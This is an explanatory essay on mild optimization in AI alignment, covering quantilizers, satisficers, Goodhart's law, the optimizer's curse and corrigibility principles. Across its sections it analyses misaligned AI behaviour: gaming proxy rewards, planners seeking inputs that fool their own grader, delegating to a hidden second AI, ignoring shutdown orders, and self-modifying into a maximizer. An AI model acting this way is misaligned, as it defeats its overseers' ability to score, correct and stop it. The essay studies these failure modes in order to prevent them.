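# Mild optimization inside an agent's reasoning: search, planning and the choice of what to think about

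## What mild optimization is and where an agent optimizes

Mild optimization means pursuing an objective up to a good enough level and no further. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what their designers intend. In the usual example, given in Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in a wiki about alignment, someone asks a highly capable AI system to paint one car pink. A mildly optimizing system paints the car and stops. A system that optimizes as hard as it can might go on to fill the galaxies with pink cars.

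The natural repair is to give no credit for a second car. Let the agent's utility function, the rule that assigns a number to every outcome, return 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. But an agent in an uncertain world can only choose between plans, which it ranks by expected utility, the average of the utility over everything that might happen. Under the 0-or-1 function, a plan's expected utility is the probability that at least one car ends up pink, so a plan with a 0.9999 probability of success still ranks above one with 0.999. The paint could flake, the agent's camera could be faulty, or someone could steal the car, so a second coat, a second camera or a million spare pink cars would each slightly raise the probability of success.

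According to Arbital, an agent will use up all available energy if every prospect has a slightly better one that takes one more erg. That is a strong condition, and a real agent might run out of improvements well before then. Still, nothing in the bounded utility function makes it stop at one car. A penalty for side effects has a similar weakness, because an agent that minimizes its measured impact will drive the measurement as close to zero as it can, and in doing so may exploit any flaw in how its designers defined impact.

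### Proxy objectives and Goodhart's law

Designers can rarely write down everything they care about, so the agent works with a proxy objective, a score that only approximates what they want. Pushing a proxy to its extreme can do harm that pushing an exactly right objective would not. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists several cases. An agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners maximized its score by travelling in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly, and never completed the race. Simulated creatures evolved for walking speed grew large legs and fell over.

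The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind it. In the regressional kind, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise in the score. In the extremal kind, selection reaches unusual cases where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the causal kind, someone acts on the proxy in a way that breaks its link to the goal, as when a teacher alters students' grades without teaching them anything. In the adversarial kind, another agent with goals of its own exploits the measure.

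An example from Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* shows how noise alone can lead an agent to choose badly. The agent must choose among ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and its estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and its estimates for those have a standard deviation of $100. All the estimates are unbiased. Yet the highest estimate belongs to a losing action about nine times in ten, because five very noisy estimates will nearly always include one that is far too high. The average error in the highest estimate grows as the agent considers more options. An agent that knew how noisy each estimate was could discount the noisier ones, but it would then depend on its figures for the noise, which can also be wrong.

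But not every proxy error makes hard selection harmful. Suppose the proxy equals the true value plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and equally variable. A formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) then implies that an option scoring 4 points above average has an expected true value 2 points above average, so the top-scoring option is still the best pick. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the Goodhart effect is weak when errors are normally distributed. If the errors instead follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, enormous errors are rare but not negligible, and among the top-scoring options a higher score goes with a *lower* true value.

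Gao and his co-authors also tested this experimentally. They used one large reward model, a network that scores text for how well people would like it, as the source of the true score, and trained smaller reward models to reproduce its judgements. They then optimized a language model against these smaller models, the proxies. The true score rose at first and later fell. Under the simple normal-noise account, it should have kept rising with the proxy score, so either the noise had a different shape or another of the four mechanisms was at work. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the stretch where more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward.

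The error in the proxy can also be small. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a simple model with a stepping stone and a final goal. If the proxy attaches even a small reward to the stepping stone, staying there permanently can be optimal under the proxy.

### Maximizers, satisficers and quantilizers

Because hard selection exposes these errors, much of the work on mildness concerns the rule that picks the final action. Three such rules recur in this work.

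A maximizer picks the option with the highest expected score. With a proxy objective, this is the option with the largest sum of real merit and error.

A satisficer accepts any option above a set threshold, such as a 0.95 probability that a car is pink. It can stop early, but the rule doesn't require mild optimization, because a plan with a probability of 0.99999999 also meets the threshold, and a plan to build a maximizer to do the task may too.

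A quantilizer takes a given distribution over actions, called the base distribution, and samples at random from its top fraction *q*, ranked by expected score. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment research group. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, suggests a base distribution that weights each action by how likely a human is to take it, so that a 0.1-quantilizer draws from the best tenth of what a person might do. At *q* = 1 the quantilizer imitates the base distribution, and as *q* shrinks towards zero it becomes a maximizer over the actions in that distribution.

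A toy example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) lets one compare the rules. A text generator has three possible outputs; call them A, B and C. It produces A and B with probability 0.49 each and C with probability 0.02. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy reward mixes true quality with a spurious feature that C has in abundance, and comes out at 0.62 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.64 for C. On ordinary outputs the proxy looks informative, since A beats B on both counts and C hardly ever turns up. The example itself concerns only hard optimization of the reward, but the other rules are easy to run on the same numbers:

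| Rule | A | B | C | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.5 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Maximizer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Satisficer, threshold 0.6 | either A or C | never | either A or C | anywhere from 0.40 to 0.90 |

Some selection improves the result here, but too much makes it worse. At *q* = 0.02 the quantilizer keeps only C and does as badly as the maximizer. The satisficer's result depends entirely on which acceptable output it finds first, and the rule doesn't specify the order of search.

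The numbers make mild optimization look a little better than it is, because the proxy ranks A and B correctly. If the proxy had ranked B above A, gentle selection would also have made the outcome worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that lower optimization pressure does not repair an unreliable reward signal.

### Measuring selection in bits and nats

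A unit of optimization helps in comparing a mild rule with a hard one. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed taking the probability that an equally good or better outcome would occur without any optimization, and measuring optimization in bits as the base-two logarithm of one over that probability. Each additional bit halves that probability, so a one-in-a-million result counts as 19.9 bits. Using the natural logarithm instead gives the measure in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits.

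If an agent keeps the best 100 of 1,000 equally likely plans, the probability of each kept plan rises from 0.001 to 0.01, and the probability of each of the other 900 falls to zero. A plan's density ratio is its new probability divided by its old one, which is 10 for every kept plan. The base-two logarithm of 10 is 3.3 and its natural logarithm is 2.3, so keeping the best tenth of a set amounts to 3.3 bits, or 2.3 nats, of selection. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new distribution from the old is the average logarithm of the density ratio, taken over the new distribution. Every kept plan has the same ratio, so the KL divergence here is also 2.3 nats.

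The two measures differ when the ratios are unequal. In the table above, the 0.1-quantilizer makes C, the rare bad output, ten times as likely as before and A only 1.6 times as likely, yet the average is only 0.85 nats. A quantilizer never makes any action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was, and its safety guarantee depends on that limit. A small KL divergence does not impose such a limit on each action.

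KL divergence is nevertheless the standard measure in experiments with language models. In best-of-*n* sampling, a common method of optimization, the model writes *n* answers and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence from the original model is then ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. For the best of ten that is 1.4 nats, less than the 2.3 for keeping only the top tenth of answers, because the best of ten draws falls outside the top tenth about a third of the time. Even for the best of sixty thousand, it is only about 10 nats. Gao and colleagues fitted the true score under this method, measured from its starting value, with the curve *R* = *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants for a given reward model. The curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence, so a system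 that did best at 2 nats would have lost its whole gain by 8.

Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different optimization methods, because reinforcement learning, the usual alternative to best-of-*n*, uses far more of it to reach a similar proxy score. A count of bits also depends on the starting distribution. *How to measure optimisation power* raises this problem by asking what "a million random tries" means. Selecting the best tenth of what careful people might do and selecting the best tenth of what a powerful planner might produce both count as 3.3 bits, but the resulting sets of actions may be very different.

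### The stages of a decision

So far the agent has been given its options and their scores. Real agents have to produce both, and they can select at several stages of a single decision. The agent learns a model of the world, chooses what to think about, generates options, evaluates them, and chooses one. At some point it also has to decide to stop.

An agent can optimize while it generates candidate actions, before it chooses one. The cross-entropy method, a search technique common in control problems, draws a sample from a distribution over candidate solutions, scores it, refocuses the distribution on a top-scoring percentage, and repeats. In *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles*, Goschin, Weinstein and Littman (2013) found that, when scores are noisy, this loop favours solutions by a quantile of their scores instead of by their expected value. Each round resembles one step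 of a quantilizer, and the selection compounds across rounds. If every round kept the best tenth of what the previous round left, five rounds would reach one candidate in 100,000, or 16.6 bits of selection. The agent could then draw its action at random from the final batch, with no selection in the final choice.

An agent can also optimize while evaluating plans. If it reruns a noisy simulation of each plan and keeps the most favourable result, it is selecting for error before it has compared any two plans. A stopping rule can also select among plans, even if the rule sounds modest. If an agent searches until some plan scores above 0.999, and one plan in a million scores that high, it will examine a million plans on average. The agent can also optimize when choosing what to think about. The painting agent could think about brands of paint or about ways to keep the owner from ever repainting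 the car. If it always picks the question with the largest expected gain in score, it is optimizing before it has any plans.

Learning a world model is somewhat different. Training also applies strong selection, but for accurate predictions, and an accurate belief about paint does not by itself favour any particular number of pink cars. This kind of selection is called epistemic optimization, and whether it is safe to push to the limit is a separate question from whether it is safe to push the search for a high score that far.

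Optimization pressure can enter easily because, as Arbital notes, taking the top-ranked candidate is no harder than taking a random high-ranking one at many steps of cognition. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) concerns groups of AI agents that carry out research together. In these systems, the proxy is the component that evaluates results, and the optimization pressure is how aggressively the controlling policy searches against that component. Two systems with identical evaluators can therefore differ widely in the pressure they apply.

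In the three-output example, suppose that a planner searching for high proxy reward supplies the options to the 0.1-quantilizer, and that its search raises C's share of them from 2 per cent to 10. The top tenth now consists of C alone, so the quantilizer returns C every time, as a maximizer would, even though its rule and *q* have not changed. A different planner might leave C's share where it was, or lower it. The central question about mildness inside an agent's reasoning is therefore whether a mild final choice is enough if the agent optimizes as hard as it can when it searches, plans or chooses what to think about.

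## Mild choice and mild search as two different properties

An agent can choose mildly after a hard search, or choose hard after a mild one. To tell the two apart exactly, follow a single plan through a decision. Let *b* be the probability that an undirected source of plans would propose it, *s* its average share of the options that the agent's search produces, and *f* the probability that the agent finally acts on it. Then

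*f*/*b* = (*s*/*b*) × (*f*/*s*)

The left side is the plan's density ratio for the whole decision, which is how many times more likely optimization of any kind has made the plan. The factor *s*/*b* comes from the search, and *f*/*s* comes from the rule that picks the final action. Search is mild when *s*/*b* stays small for every plan, and choice is mild when *f*/*s* stays small for every plan. Both are matters of degree and depend on what one takes as the undirected source. An agent can also select for high scores while it evaluates plans, so evaluation counts as part of the search, and an option here means a plan together with its score.

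The factors multiply, so limiting one does not limit the product. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 keeps *f*/*s* at 10 or less. But if its search has made some plan 100,000 times as likely as before, the quantilizer may act on that plan a million times as often as an undirected agent would.

The agent that has to paint one car pink can illustrate all four combinations:

| | Mild choice | Hard choice |
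|---|---|---|
| **Mild search** | Thinks of ten ordinary ways to paint the car and picks any that seems good enough | Thinks of ten ordinary ways and picks the one with the highest score |
| **Hard search** | Rewrites ten plans over and over, keeping every change that raises the score, then picks one of the results at random | Rewrites the plans in the same way, then picks the result with the highest score |

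The agent at the top right maximizes in its final choice, but picking the best of ten ordinary plans can't make any plan more than ten times as likely as it was, the same limit as for the 0.1-quantilizer. The agent at the bottom left chooses at random, which is the mildest choice rule, but it will nearly always act on a plan that an undirected source would almost never have proposed.

### What counts as search

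These definitions apply only to systems that search. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that a system is an optimizer if it internally searches through possible plans, strategies, policies or actions according to some objective. He cares about the objective because so much selection goes into finding candidates that satisfy it.

Abram Demski thinks this covers only half of what people mean by optimization. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), he separates selection from control. A selection process can construct any option in its space, get feedback on how good that option is, and try again, and only the final output matters. His standard example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly alters a candidate solution and tests the result. A control process follows a single path and can't start over. A heat-seeking missile, for example, adjusts its course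 as it flies, and every adjustment affects where it can go next. A chess program does both. Playing a game well move by move is a control problem, and the program chooses each move through selection, by examining many possibilities.

Mild search is a property of selection. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without comparing any options, so it has no search to make milder. Demski thinks a controller could still optimize powerfully, and be severely misaligned, without using selection internally. Such a controller has no *s* to measure, only the overall ratio *f*/*b*. Even that ratio is hard to determine, because the controller takes one path and somebody has to decide which other paths it might have taken.

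Demski also finds control inside search. A powerful search algorithm is good at choosing which option to evaluate next, and these choices matter because each evaluation uses processing power. The simplest selection process, a filter that accepts or rejects options in a single pass, has a limited ability to optimize. Natural selection repeats the filtering over many generations and optimizes much more strongly. So two searches may examine the same number of options and differ enormously in how strongly they optimize.

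Demski admits to still being somewhat confused about the distinction, and suggests that it may separate two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of system. This matters little here, because one can still look inside a chess program and ask how strongly it selects among the moves it examines.

### Satisficing as a rule for stopping

The best-known rule for searching less comes from economics. The standard theory assumed a person who knows the alternatives and computes which is best. Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) proposed a simpler procedure, examining alternatives one at a time and sorting them into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. For example, a man selling his house might regard $15,000 as acceptable. He has to answer each offer before he sees the next, and he takes the first one that meets his price. Similarly, a chess player needs only a "good" move.

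The word "satisficing" came a year later (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022, *Satisficing*). In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon defined it as a way of ending a search. The decision-maker has an aspiration level, an idea of how good an alternative he should find, and as soon as he finds one that good, he stops searching and chooses it.

Alignment researchers often use "satisficing" for something weaker. Arbital's satisficer follows a rule for accepting an option, however it found it. Suppose its threshold is 0.95, and it finds a plan worth 0.96 but keeps refining it for another week. It has broken Simon's rule, because it should have stopped at 0.96, but it has complied with the acceptance rule.

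Economists have also come to use the word "satisficing" for some models that maximize. Artinger and colleagues divide models of satisficing under known risks into those with a search and those without one. In one of the models without a search, which Borch published in 1968, a decision-maker minimizes the probability of bankruptcy. This is mathematically the same as maximizing a utility function that equals 0 below the aspiration level and 1 at or above it. The agent that gets no credit for a second pink car has the same utility function.

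Simon's own rule is much closer to mild search but doesn't guarantee it, partly because the amount of selection depends on the order in which the agent examines its options. Simon noted that buyers come to the house seller in a definite sequence, but that he had no theory to predict which alternative a chess player would examine first. If the options come in random order, stopping at the first satisfactory one keeps selection low. Chess players, however, look for a position that is clearly won and for a move that might lead there. From experiments with two middle-game positions, Simon estimated that this kind of procedure reduced about 10²⁴ possible lines of play to fewer than 100 that the player needed to examine. Most of the selection must therefore have come from the player's decisions about which lines to examine rather than from the stopping rule.

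The other gap is that the threshold moves. In Simon's account, a person's aspiration level rises when satisfactory alternatives are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. This seems sensible for people, but an agent with a powerful search would almost always find satisfactory plans easily, so its threshold would keep rising. Simon allowed that, in the long run, choice with adapting aspiration levels might be equivalent to optimal choice once one accounts for the time and resources that search takes. Someone who wants satisficing for safety would have to keep the threshold fixed.

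Simon had no reason to worry about either gap. He wanted to explain how people with limited information and limited ability to calculate manage to decide at all. His rule helps explain this by reducing the amount of computation, which is different from reducing the amount of selection.

### The same threshold, five searches

Suppose the quality of a randomly drawn plan is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and 0.95 is good enough. An agent that draws plans at random and stops at the first adequate one needs 20 draws on average, because one plan in 20 is adequate. The quality of the plan it returns is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.95 and 1.

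Now suppose the agent draws a million plans, evaluates them all, and picks one at random from the 50,000 or so that are adequate. It has done 50,000 times as much work, but the plan it returns is again equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.95 and 1, because the agent used its evaluations only to check whether each plan clears the threshold. Someone who saw only the returned plans could not tell which procedure the agent had used.

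In hill climbing, by contrast, the agent starts from a random plan, tries small changes, and keeps those that improve it. Suppose that half the changes it tries are improvements, and that each improvement halves the distance between the plan's quality and the maximum of 1. If the agent continues until that distance is less than a millionth, it will evaluate about 39 plans on average. If it repeats the climb several times and chooses among the results at random, the plan it chooses will still be within a millionth of the maximum.

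| Procedure | Plans evaluated, on average | Quality of the returned plan | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws, stop at the first adequate plan | 20 | 0.95 to 1 | 20 |
| A million random draws, pick any adequate plan | 1,000,000 | 0.95 to 1 | 20 |
| A million random draws, pick the best | 1,000,000 | about 0.999999 | 1,000,000 |
| Hill climbing, stop at the first adequate plan | 8 | mostly 0.95 to 0.975 | 63 |
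| Hill climbing to within a millionth of the maximum | 39 | above 0.999999 | about 2,000,000 |

All five procedures satisfy the acceptance rule. The second and third do the same amount of computation, but the third applies 50,000 times the pressure. The last does about twice as much computation as the first and applies roughly 100,000 times the pressure. So computation and pressure on the options are different quantities, and we can learn little about how mildly an agent has searched by counting the plans it has considered.

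The two properties are related in one special case. If an agent draws *n* plans blindly, even taking the best can't make any plan more than *n* times as likely as it was, so limiting computation also limits pressure. Hill climbing can exceed this limit because each evaluation affects what the agent looks at next. Even the version that stops at the first adequate plan reaches a ratio of 63 after eight evaluations. Stopping early still helps a great deal, as the last two rows show.

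Real searches are rarely this efficient. Hill climbing often gets stuck on a plan that no small change improves, and the agent can't measure a real plan's quality exactly. The first two procedures are still equivalent when the scores contain errors. If some plans score above 0.95 only because of an error, they make up the same share of the adequate plans whether the agent stops at the first one or collects 50,000. With the extreme procedures, the agent will favour whichever errors produce the highest scores.

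An agent can also get other systems to do its computing. Arbital's entry considers an agent that builds a second AI to optimize hard on its behalf. This may take the first agent very little effort, but according to the entry it should not count as mild, and the second system's optimizing power should count towards the total.

### Yudkowsky's demand on every part of the system

The strictest version of mild search comes from *Project Lawful*, an online novel that Eliezer Yudkowsky was co-writing in 2022. He drafted a list of principles for corrigibility, the property of an AI system that doesn't resist correction or shutdown. In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, he explained that the principles were for a bounded system, which should carry out a single task or class of tasks without destroying the world. A reader later reposted the list as *corrigibility at some small length by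 dath ilan*. In the novel, dath ilan is a civilization whose researchers think it unwise to build such a system but have worked out the theory in case they ever need one in a hurry.

Two of the principles concern search. Under "taskishness", the system's task and every subtask in its reasoning must have limits in space, time, knowledge and effort. Yudkowsky puts this in programming terms, saying that the system has only "for" loops and no "while" loops. A "for" loop repeats a step a set number of times, but a "while" loop repeats it until some condition holds, which might take forever. For example, the system tries to list ten members of a category rather than all of them, and it stops looking for a strategy once it has found one or five minutes have passed.

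Under "mild optimization", each part of the system searches for an adequate solution and stops once it has one. No part ever searches for the best solution to a problem whose model it has learned, even if the solution is bounded in space and time and the search uses bounded effort. Yudkowsky's reason is that a hard search ends in some extreme corner of the space of solutions. Any qualities correlated with the score also become extreme, and extreme conditions are more likely to break something else.

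The worked example shows why he needs both taskishness, which limits computation, and the mildness principle, which limits optimization pressure. Hill climbing for 39 steps is a "for" loop, so it satisfies taskishness, and only the mildness principle rules it out. Drawing plans at random until one is adequate satisfies the mildness principle but is a "while" loop. The agent will need more than 100 draws about six times in a thousand, and it will never stop if no adequate plan exists.

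Max Harms, an alignment researcher who has gone through the list item by item, accepts the mildness principle almost without comment but has doubts about banning "while" loops. He imagines an AI ordered to guard a tomb indefinitely. He argues that it seems fine for this AI to have no time limit, as long as some other process ensures that safeguards such as low impact hold. He seems right about this case, because a guard that repeats the same check every minute applies no more optimization pressure in its tenth year than in its first. His condition matters more if the guard spends each year improving its plan for protecting the tomb, because it would then apply more pressure the longer it ran, and safety would depend on the other safeguards.

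One reply to Yudkowsky's post proposed limiting reasoning more directly, by subtracting a small amount of utility for every bit that flips inside the system. The penalty could grow steeply as the flips add up. This would discourage long deliberation, but because it penalizes computation, in the example it would heavily penalize the million harmless draws and hardly affect the 39 steps of hill climbing. An agent under this penalty would have a reason to prefer hill climbing, the more efficient search.

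Yudkowsky does not apply the mildness principle to small formal spaces that the designers know when they build the system. A component may presumably still find the shortest path through a fixed grid. This exemption makes sense if the danger comes from the gap between a score and what it stands for. In a small formal problem, the score stands for nothing beyond its own definition, so a hard search has no error to find, whereas a learned model of the world nearly always contains errors. He also permits somewhat more cognitive power in separate parts that only answer yes-or-no questions about safety.

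Under a further principle, "conservatism", the system should solve a problem with an ordinary banana if it can, rather than one genetically engineered for the purpose. In a search, this means choosing a solution that is unsurprising relative to the system's own probability distribution, which amounts to keeping *s*/*b* small. But Yudkowsky warns against choosing the *least* surprising solution, because a solution at that extreme may be weird in other ways.

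## Why intense inner search might defeat a mild final choice

The argument against relying on a mild final choice has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The agent's inner search selects plans by a score that contains errors.
2. This selection favours plans whose errors raise their scores, so the plans that survive it tend to be overrated.
3. A mild rule for choosing among the survivors cannot remove an error that they all share.
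4. Therefore the agent acts on a plan that it has strongly optimized for a flawed score, however mildly it made the final choice.

Part of the conclusion follows from multiplication alone, because the search has already raised the density ratio and picking at random among the survivors does not lower it. Premises 2 and 3 add that the search has selected for errors as well as merit. The argument does not yet imply any harm, since an overrated plan may only be disappointing.

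Outside small formal problems, premise 1 is true of almost any agent, because the agent computes its score from a learned and imperfect model. It would be false of an agent whose planner made little use of the score, but people disagree about whether a capable planner could work that way.

### The optimizer's curse

Premise 2 rests on the optimizer's curse, which the earlier example of ten actions with noisy estimates illustrated. Even if an agent's estimates are unbiased, the highest one will be too high on average, because an action is more likely to get the highest estimate when its error is positive.

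In the simplest case, 1,000 plans all have the same true value, and the agent's estimate of each contains an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the agent takes the top-scoring plan, it overrates that plan by about 3.2 on average. If the search instead passes the ten top-scoring plans to the agent, which picks one at random, the agent still overrates its pick by about 2.65 on average, so the random choice removes less than a fifth of the error.

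| How the agent picks from 1,000 equal plans | Average overrating |
|---|---|
| Takes the top-scoring plan | 3.24 |
| Picks at random from the top 10 | 2.65 |
| Picks at random from the top 100 | 1.75 |
| Picks at random from the top 500 | 0.80 |
| Picks at random from all 1,000 | 0 |

The errors in the ten finalists' ratings were unrelated when the agent drew the plans, but selection favored overrated plans, so nearly all of the finalists' errors are large and positive. To avoid most of this overrating, the agent would have to choose from a much wider pool. If the plans differed in true value, it would then give up some of that value too.

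The overrating here depends on the fraction of plans that reach the final choice. If the agent examines a million plans and picks at random from the top ten, the overrating rises to about 4.5. If it picks at random from the top one per cent, the overrating stays below 2.7 however many plans it examines. So more search of this kind weakens a rule that is mild only relative to the shortlist, but not one that is mild relative to the undirected source of plans.

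The overrating in this example is harmless because all the plans are equally good. Suppose instead that ten of the 1,000 plans are traps. Their true value is 5 points lower than the others', and they are hard to evaluate, so their errors have a standard deviation of 10. The top-scoring plan is then a trap about 90 per cent of the time, while a random pick from the top ten is a trap only about 23 per cent of the time. The mild rule helps a great deal because most of the finalists are ordinary plans with modest errors, so premise 3 doesn't apply to the worst error. Even so, the agent falls into a trap about 23 times as often as it would by picking at random from all 1,000 plans.

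This benefit can disappear if the agent refines plans as well as filtering them. For example, it might take the top-scoring plan, write ten variants of it and choose among those at random. If the variants inherit the original plan's flaw, the agent will usually be choosing among ten traps, and premise 3 holds in full.

Instead of choosing at random among the ten finalists, the agent could try to correct their shared error by scoring them again. If the errors in the second round were independent of those in the first, the new scores in the equal-value case would average zero, and the agent would discover that the old ones were inflated. This works for noise, such as the luck of a particular simulation, but not for a false belief in the agent's model of the world, which would cause the same mistake in both rounds. If persistent mistakes account for half the variance of the errors, the original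 top-scoring plan will still look about 1.6 points too good on the second scoring.

### Turner on adversarial inputs

In these examples the agent runs into errors by chance, but an agent that understands how its plans are scored might look for them. In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, considers designs in which one component, the actor, proposes plans and another, the grader, rates them. He argues that an actor whose only aim is to find the plan with the highest grade is searching for adversarial inputs, meaning plans that get a high grade by exploiting a flaw in the grader. He thinks the same happens when an agent considers every possible plan and picks the one with the highest score, which he calls argmax.

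He illustrates this with a mother whose child misbehaves at school. In one version, she gets the child to care about working hard and behaving well. In the other, she gets him to care about doing whatever she would *rate* as working hard and behaving well, so he picks the plan that scores highest in his mental model of her. At first the two children behave alike. As the second child gets smarter, he finds that plans involving the gym teacher score slightly higher, because his mother has a crush on the gym teacher. Eventually he discovers that writing strange symbols on a blackboard and tilting his head 63 degrees makes his model of her return 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9.

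Turner thinks a better grader would not solve the problem. He is about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90 per cent confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the actor. He also does not think a simpler goal would help much, since a superintelligent actor could exploit a grader for planting flowers just as it could exploit one for human values.

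He also gives a reason to doubt that a random choice among the top-graded plans would be safe. Suppose a plan is a long sequence of actions, and the actor can fool the grader either directly or by building a second AI to do it. If building the AI takes fewer steps, more plans will include it, because more steps are left free to vary. With ten possible actions at each step, a trick that is ten steps shorter appears in roughly ten billion times as many plans. A plan chosen at random from the top-graded ones would then almost always involve building the AI.

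But the same counting favours a mild choice when the honest plan is the shortest. If any plan with at least a 0.95 probability of a pink car gets full marks, then buying paint and painting the car gets them in fewer steps than building an AI does. Honest plans would greatly outnumber tricks. Turner suspects that many bad plans would also get full marks, and he is probably right, but the chance of picking one at random depends on their share of the plans with full marks, not their number. A grade without a ceiling is much worse, because the highest-scoring plans may all be tricks. The count also assumes that the shortlist is a fair sample of the adequate plans, which a search that keeps refining plans for a higher grade will not produce.

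One of Turner's readers objected that he had confused two kinds of grader. An actor can manipulate a grader in the outside world, such as a person, by acting on it. A grader inside the agent's head can also make mistakes, but the reader saw no reason to connect those mistakes with open-ended tasks or dangerous actions. Turner replied that he meant the grader in the head. He said that open-ended tasks are harder to grade reliably because more can happen in them and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with plan length.

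This explains why errors should be more common in open-ended tasks, but it doesn't show that they should be dangerous. A child who writes symbols on a blackboard instead of doing his schoolwork does little harm beyond the missed work. The search is dangerous only if it favours overrated plans that also have large effects. That seems likely if the grade has no ceiling and depends on how much of something the agent produces. It is less clear if the agent only has to paint a car.

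Another reader suggested using many graders, each trained differently, and choosing plans they agree on. This is a more elaborate way of scoring the finalists again, and it helps to the extent that the graders make different mistakes. The reader suspected that a superintelligent actor could still exploit it. Turner objected that it leaves one part of the system trying to trick the others.

### Planning without searching for the highest score

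Turner responds to the problem by rejecting premise 1, at least in its strong form. He says that he usually considers at most three plans, and that these come mostly from learned habits of thought. A sensible agent would not consider every plan, and would avoid whole regions where it expected to find plans that fool it, much as a person might decline to spend an afternoon imagining the most manipulative argument possible.

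A reader explained why an agent might choose to search mildly of its own accord. An agent running argmax predicts what would happen if it carried out plan X, but not what would happen if it *generated* plans by method Y. If it also evaluated the method, it would predict that an exhaustive search would return a plan that fools its own grader, and it would drop the method. The optimizer's curse therefore gives an agent a selfish reason to search mildly, provided it wants what the grade stands for. An agent that wants only the grade has no such reason, because it counts a plan that fools the grader as a success.

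Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, argued that an AI that doesn't try to find the best plan will lose in a fair competition with another designer's AI that does. Turner thought this was backwards, because an agent that considers every plan has to spend effort defending its evaluations against traps that its own search keeps finding.

Wei Dai answered that closing off part of the space still leaves the agent searching the rest. People search very little by these standards, yet they regularly invent dangerous ideologies and fall for them. An AI as competent as a whole society might have to search as much as a society does. Turner accepted that dangerous thoughts might be more common than he had assumed, but maintained that an agent trying to avoid them is in a much better position than one trying to find them.

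Both points seem right, and the number of plans considered does little to decide between them. Simon's chess players examine fewer than 100 lines of play because they have already excluded nearly all the others. Similarly, an agent that considers three plans may have selected very strongly for a high score while generating them. To reject premise 1, one would have to show that the three plans were generated with little use of the score.

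A third reader described such a process by comparing human planning to an image generator, which starts from a model of what plausible images look like while a classifier nudges the result towards the requested subject. Discarding the model and searching for the image the classifier scored highest would produce meaningless noise. Similarly, a planner could start from plausible plans and let the score nudge it towards the better ones.

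A later comment in the discussion gave the mathematics. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the planner would propose plan *x* without any score, and let *U*(*x*) be the plan's score. If the planner adopts the distribution that maximizes the expected score minus the KL divergence from *p*, the probability of each plan is proportional to *p*(*x*)e^*U*(*x*). A higher score therefore raises a plan's probability, but a plan that the planner would rarely propose without the score starts with a very low probability.

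This protection weakens as the trap's score rises. Suppose the planner would propose a trap once in a trillion times, and the trap scores 10 points more than the ordinary plans, which all score about the same. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, the trap's probability rises to about one in 45 million, still tiny. With a lead of 28 points, however, the trap becomes more likely than all the ordinary plans together. If the trap scores 10 million, as in the story of the child, no realistic starting probability is low enough to make it an unlikely choice.

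So this kind of planning is mild only if the scores stay within a narrow range. Wei Dai made a similar point about softmax, a rule that picks each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Suppose an AI with a flawed objective expects to score vastly higher by ignoring a shutdown order. Under softmax, it will almost certainly ignore the order, much as it would under argmax, which always picks the option with the highest score.

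### Delegation and reflective stability

Hard optimization can also come after a mild choice, if the agent chooses to create a maximizer. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong argues that a satisficer able to modify itself has an easy way of meeting its threshold, which is to turn itself into a maximizer. His satisficer has a threshold for expected utility. If it gets one point per paperclip and its threshold is nine, it is content once it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten paperclips. The argument starts from an inequality, which one can write as

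E[*U* | a maximizer of *U* exists] ≥ E[*U* | a satisficer of *U* exists]

A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility. So a satisficer with a strategy that meets its threshold could also meet it by becoming a maximizer and leaving the choice of strategy to its new self. This is easier when the strategy is complicated and self-modification is simple. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximizers unless their designers find an extremely good way to forbid this self-modification.

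Armstrong allows one exception, in which other agents penalize the satisficer specifically for becoming a maximizer. A larger problem is that the inequality shows only that becoming a maximizer would be acceptable. If the agent will meet its threshold anyway, it has no reason to prefer the change. When a reader raised this, Armstrong replied that remaining a satisficer might not be enough to meet the threshold.

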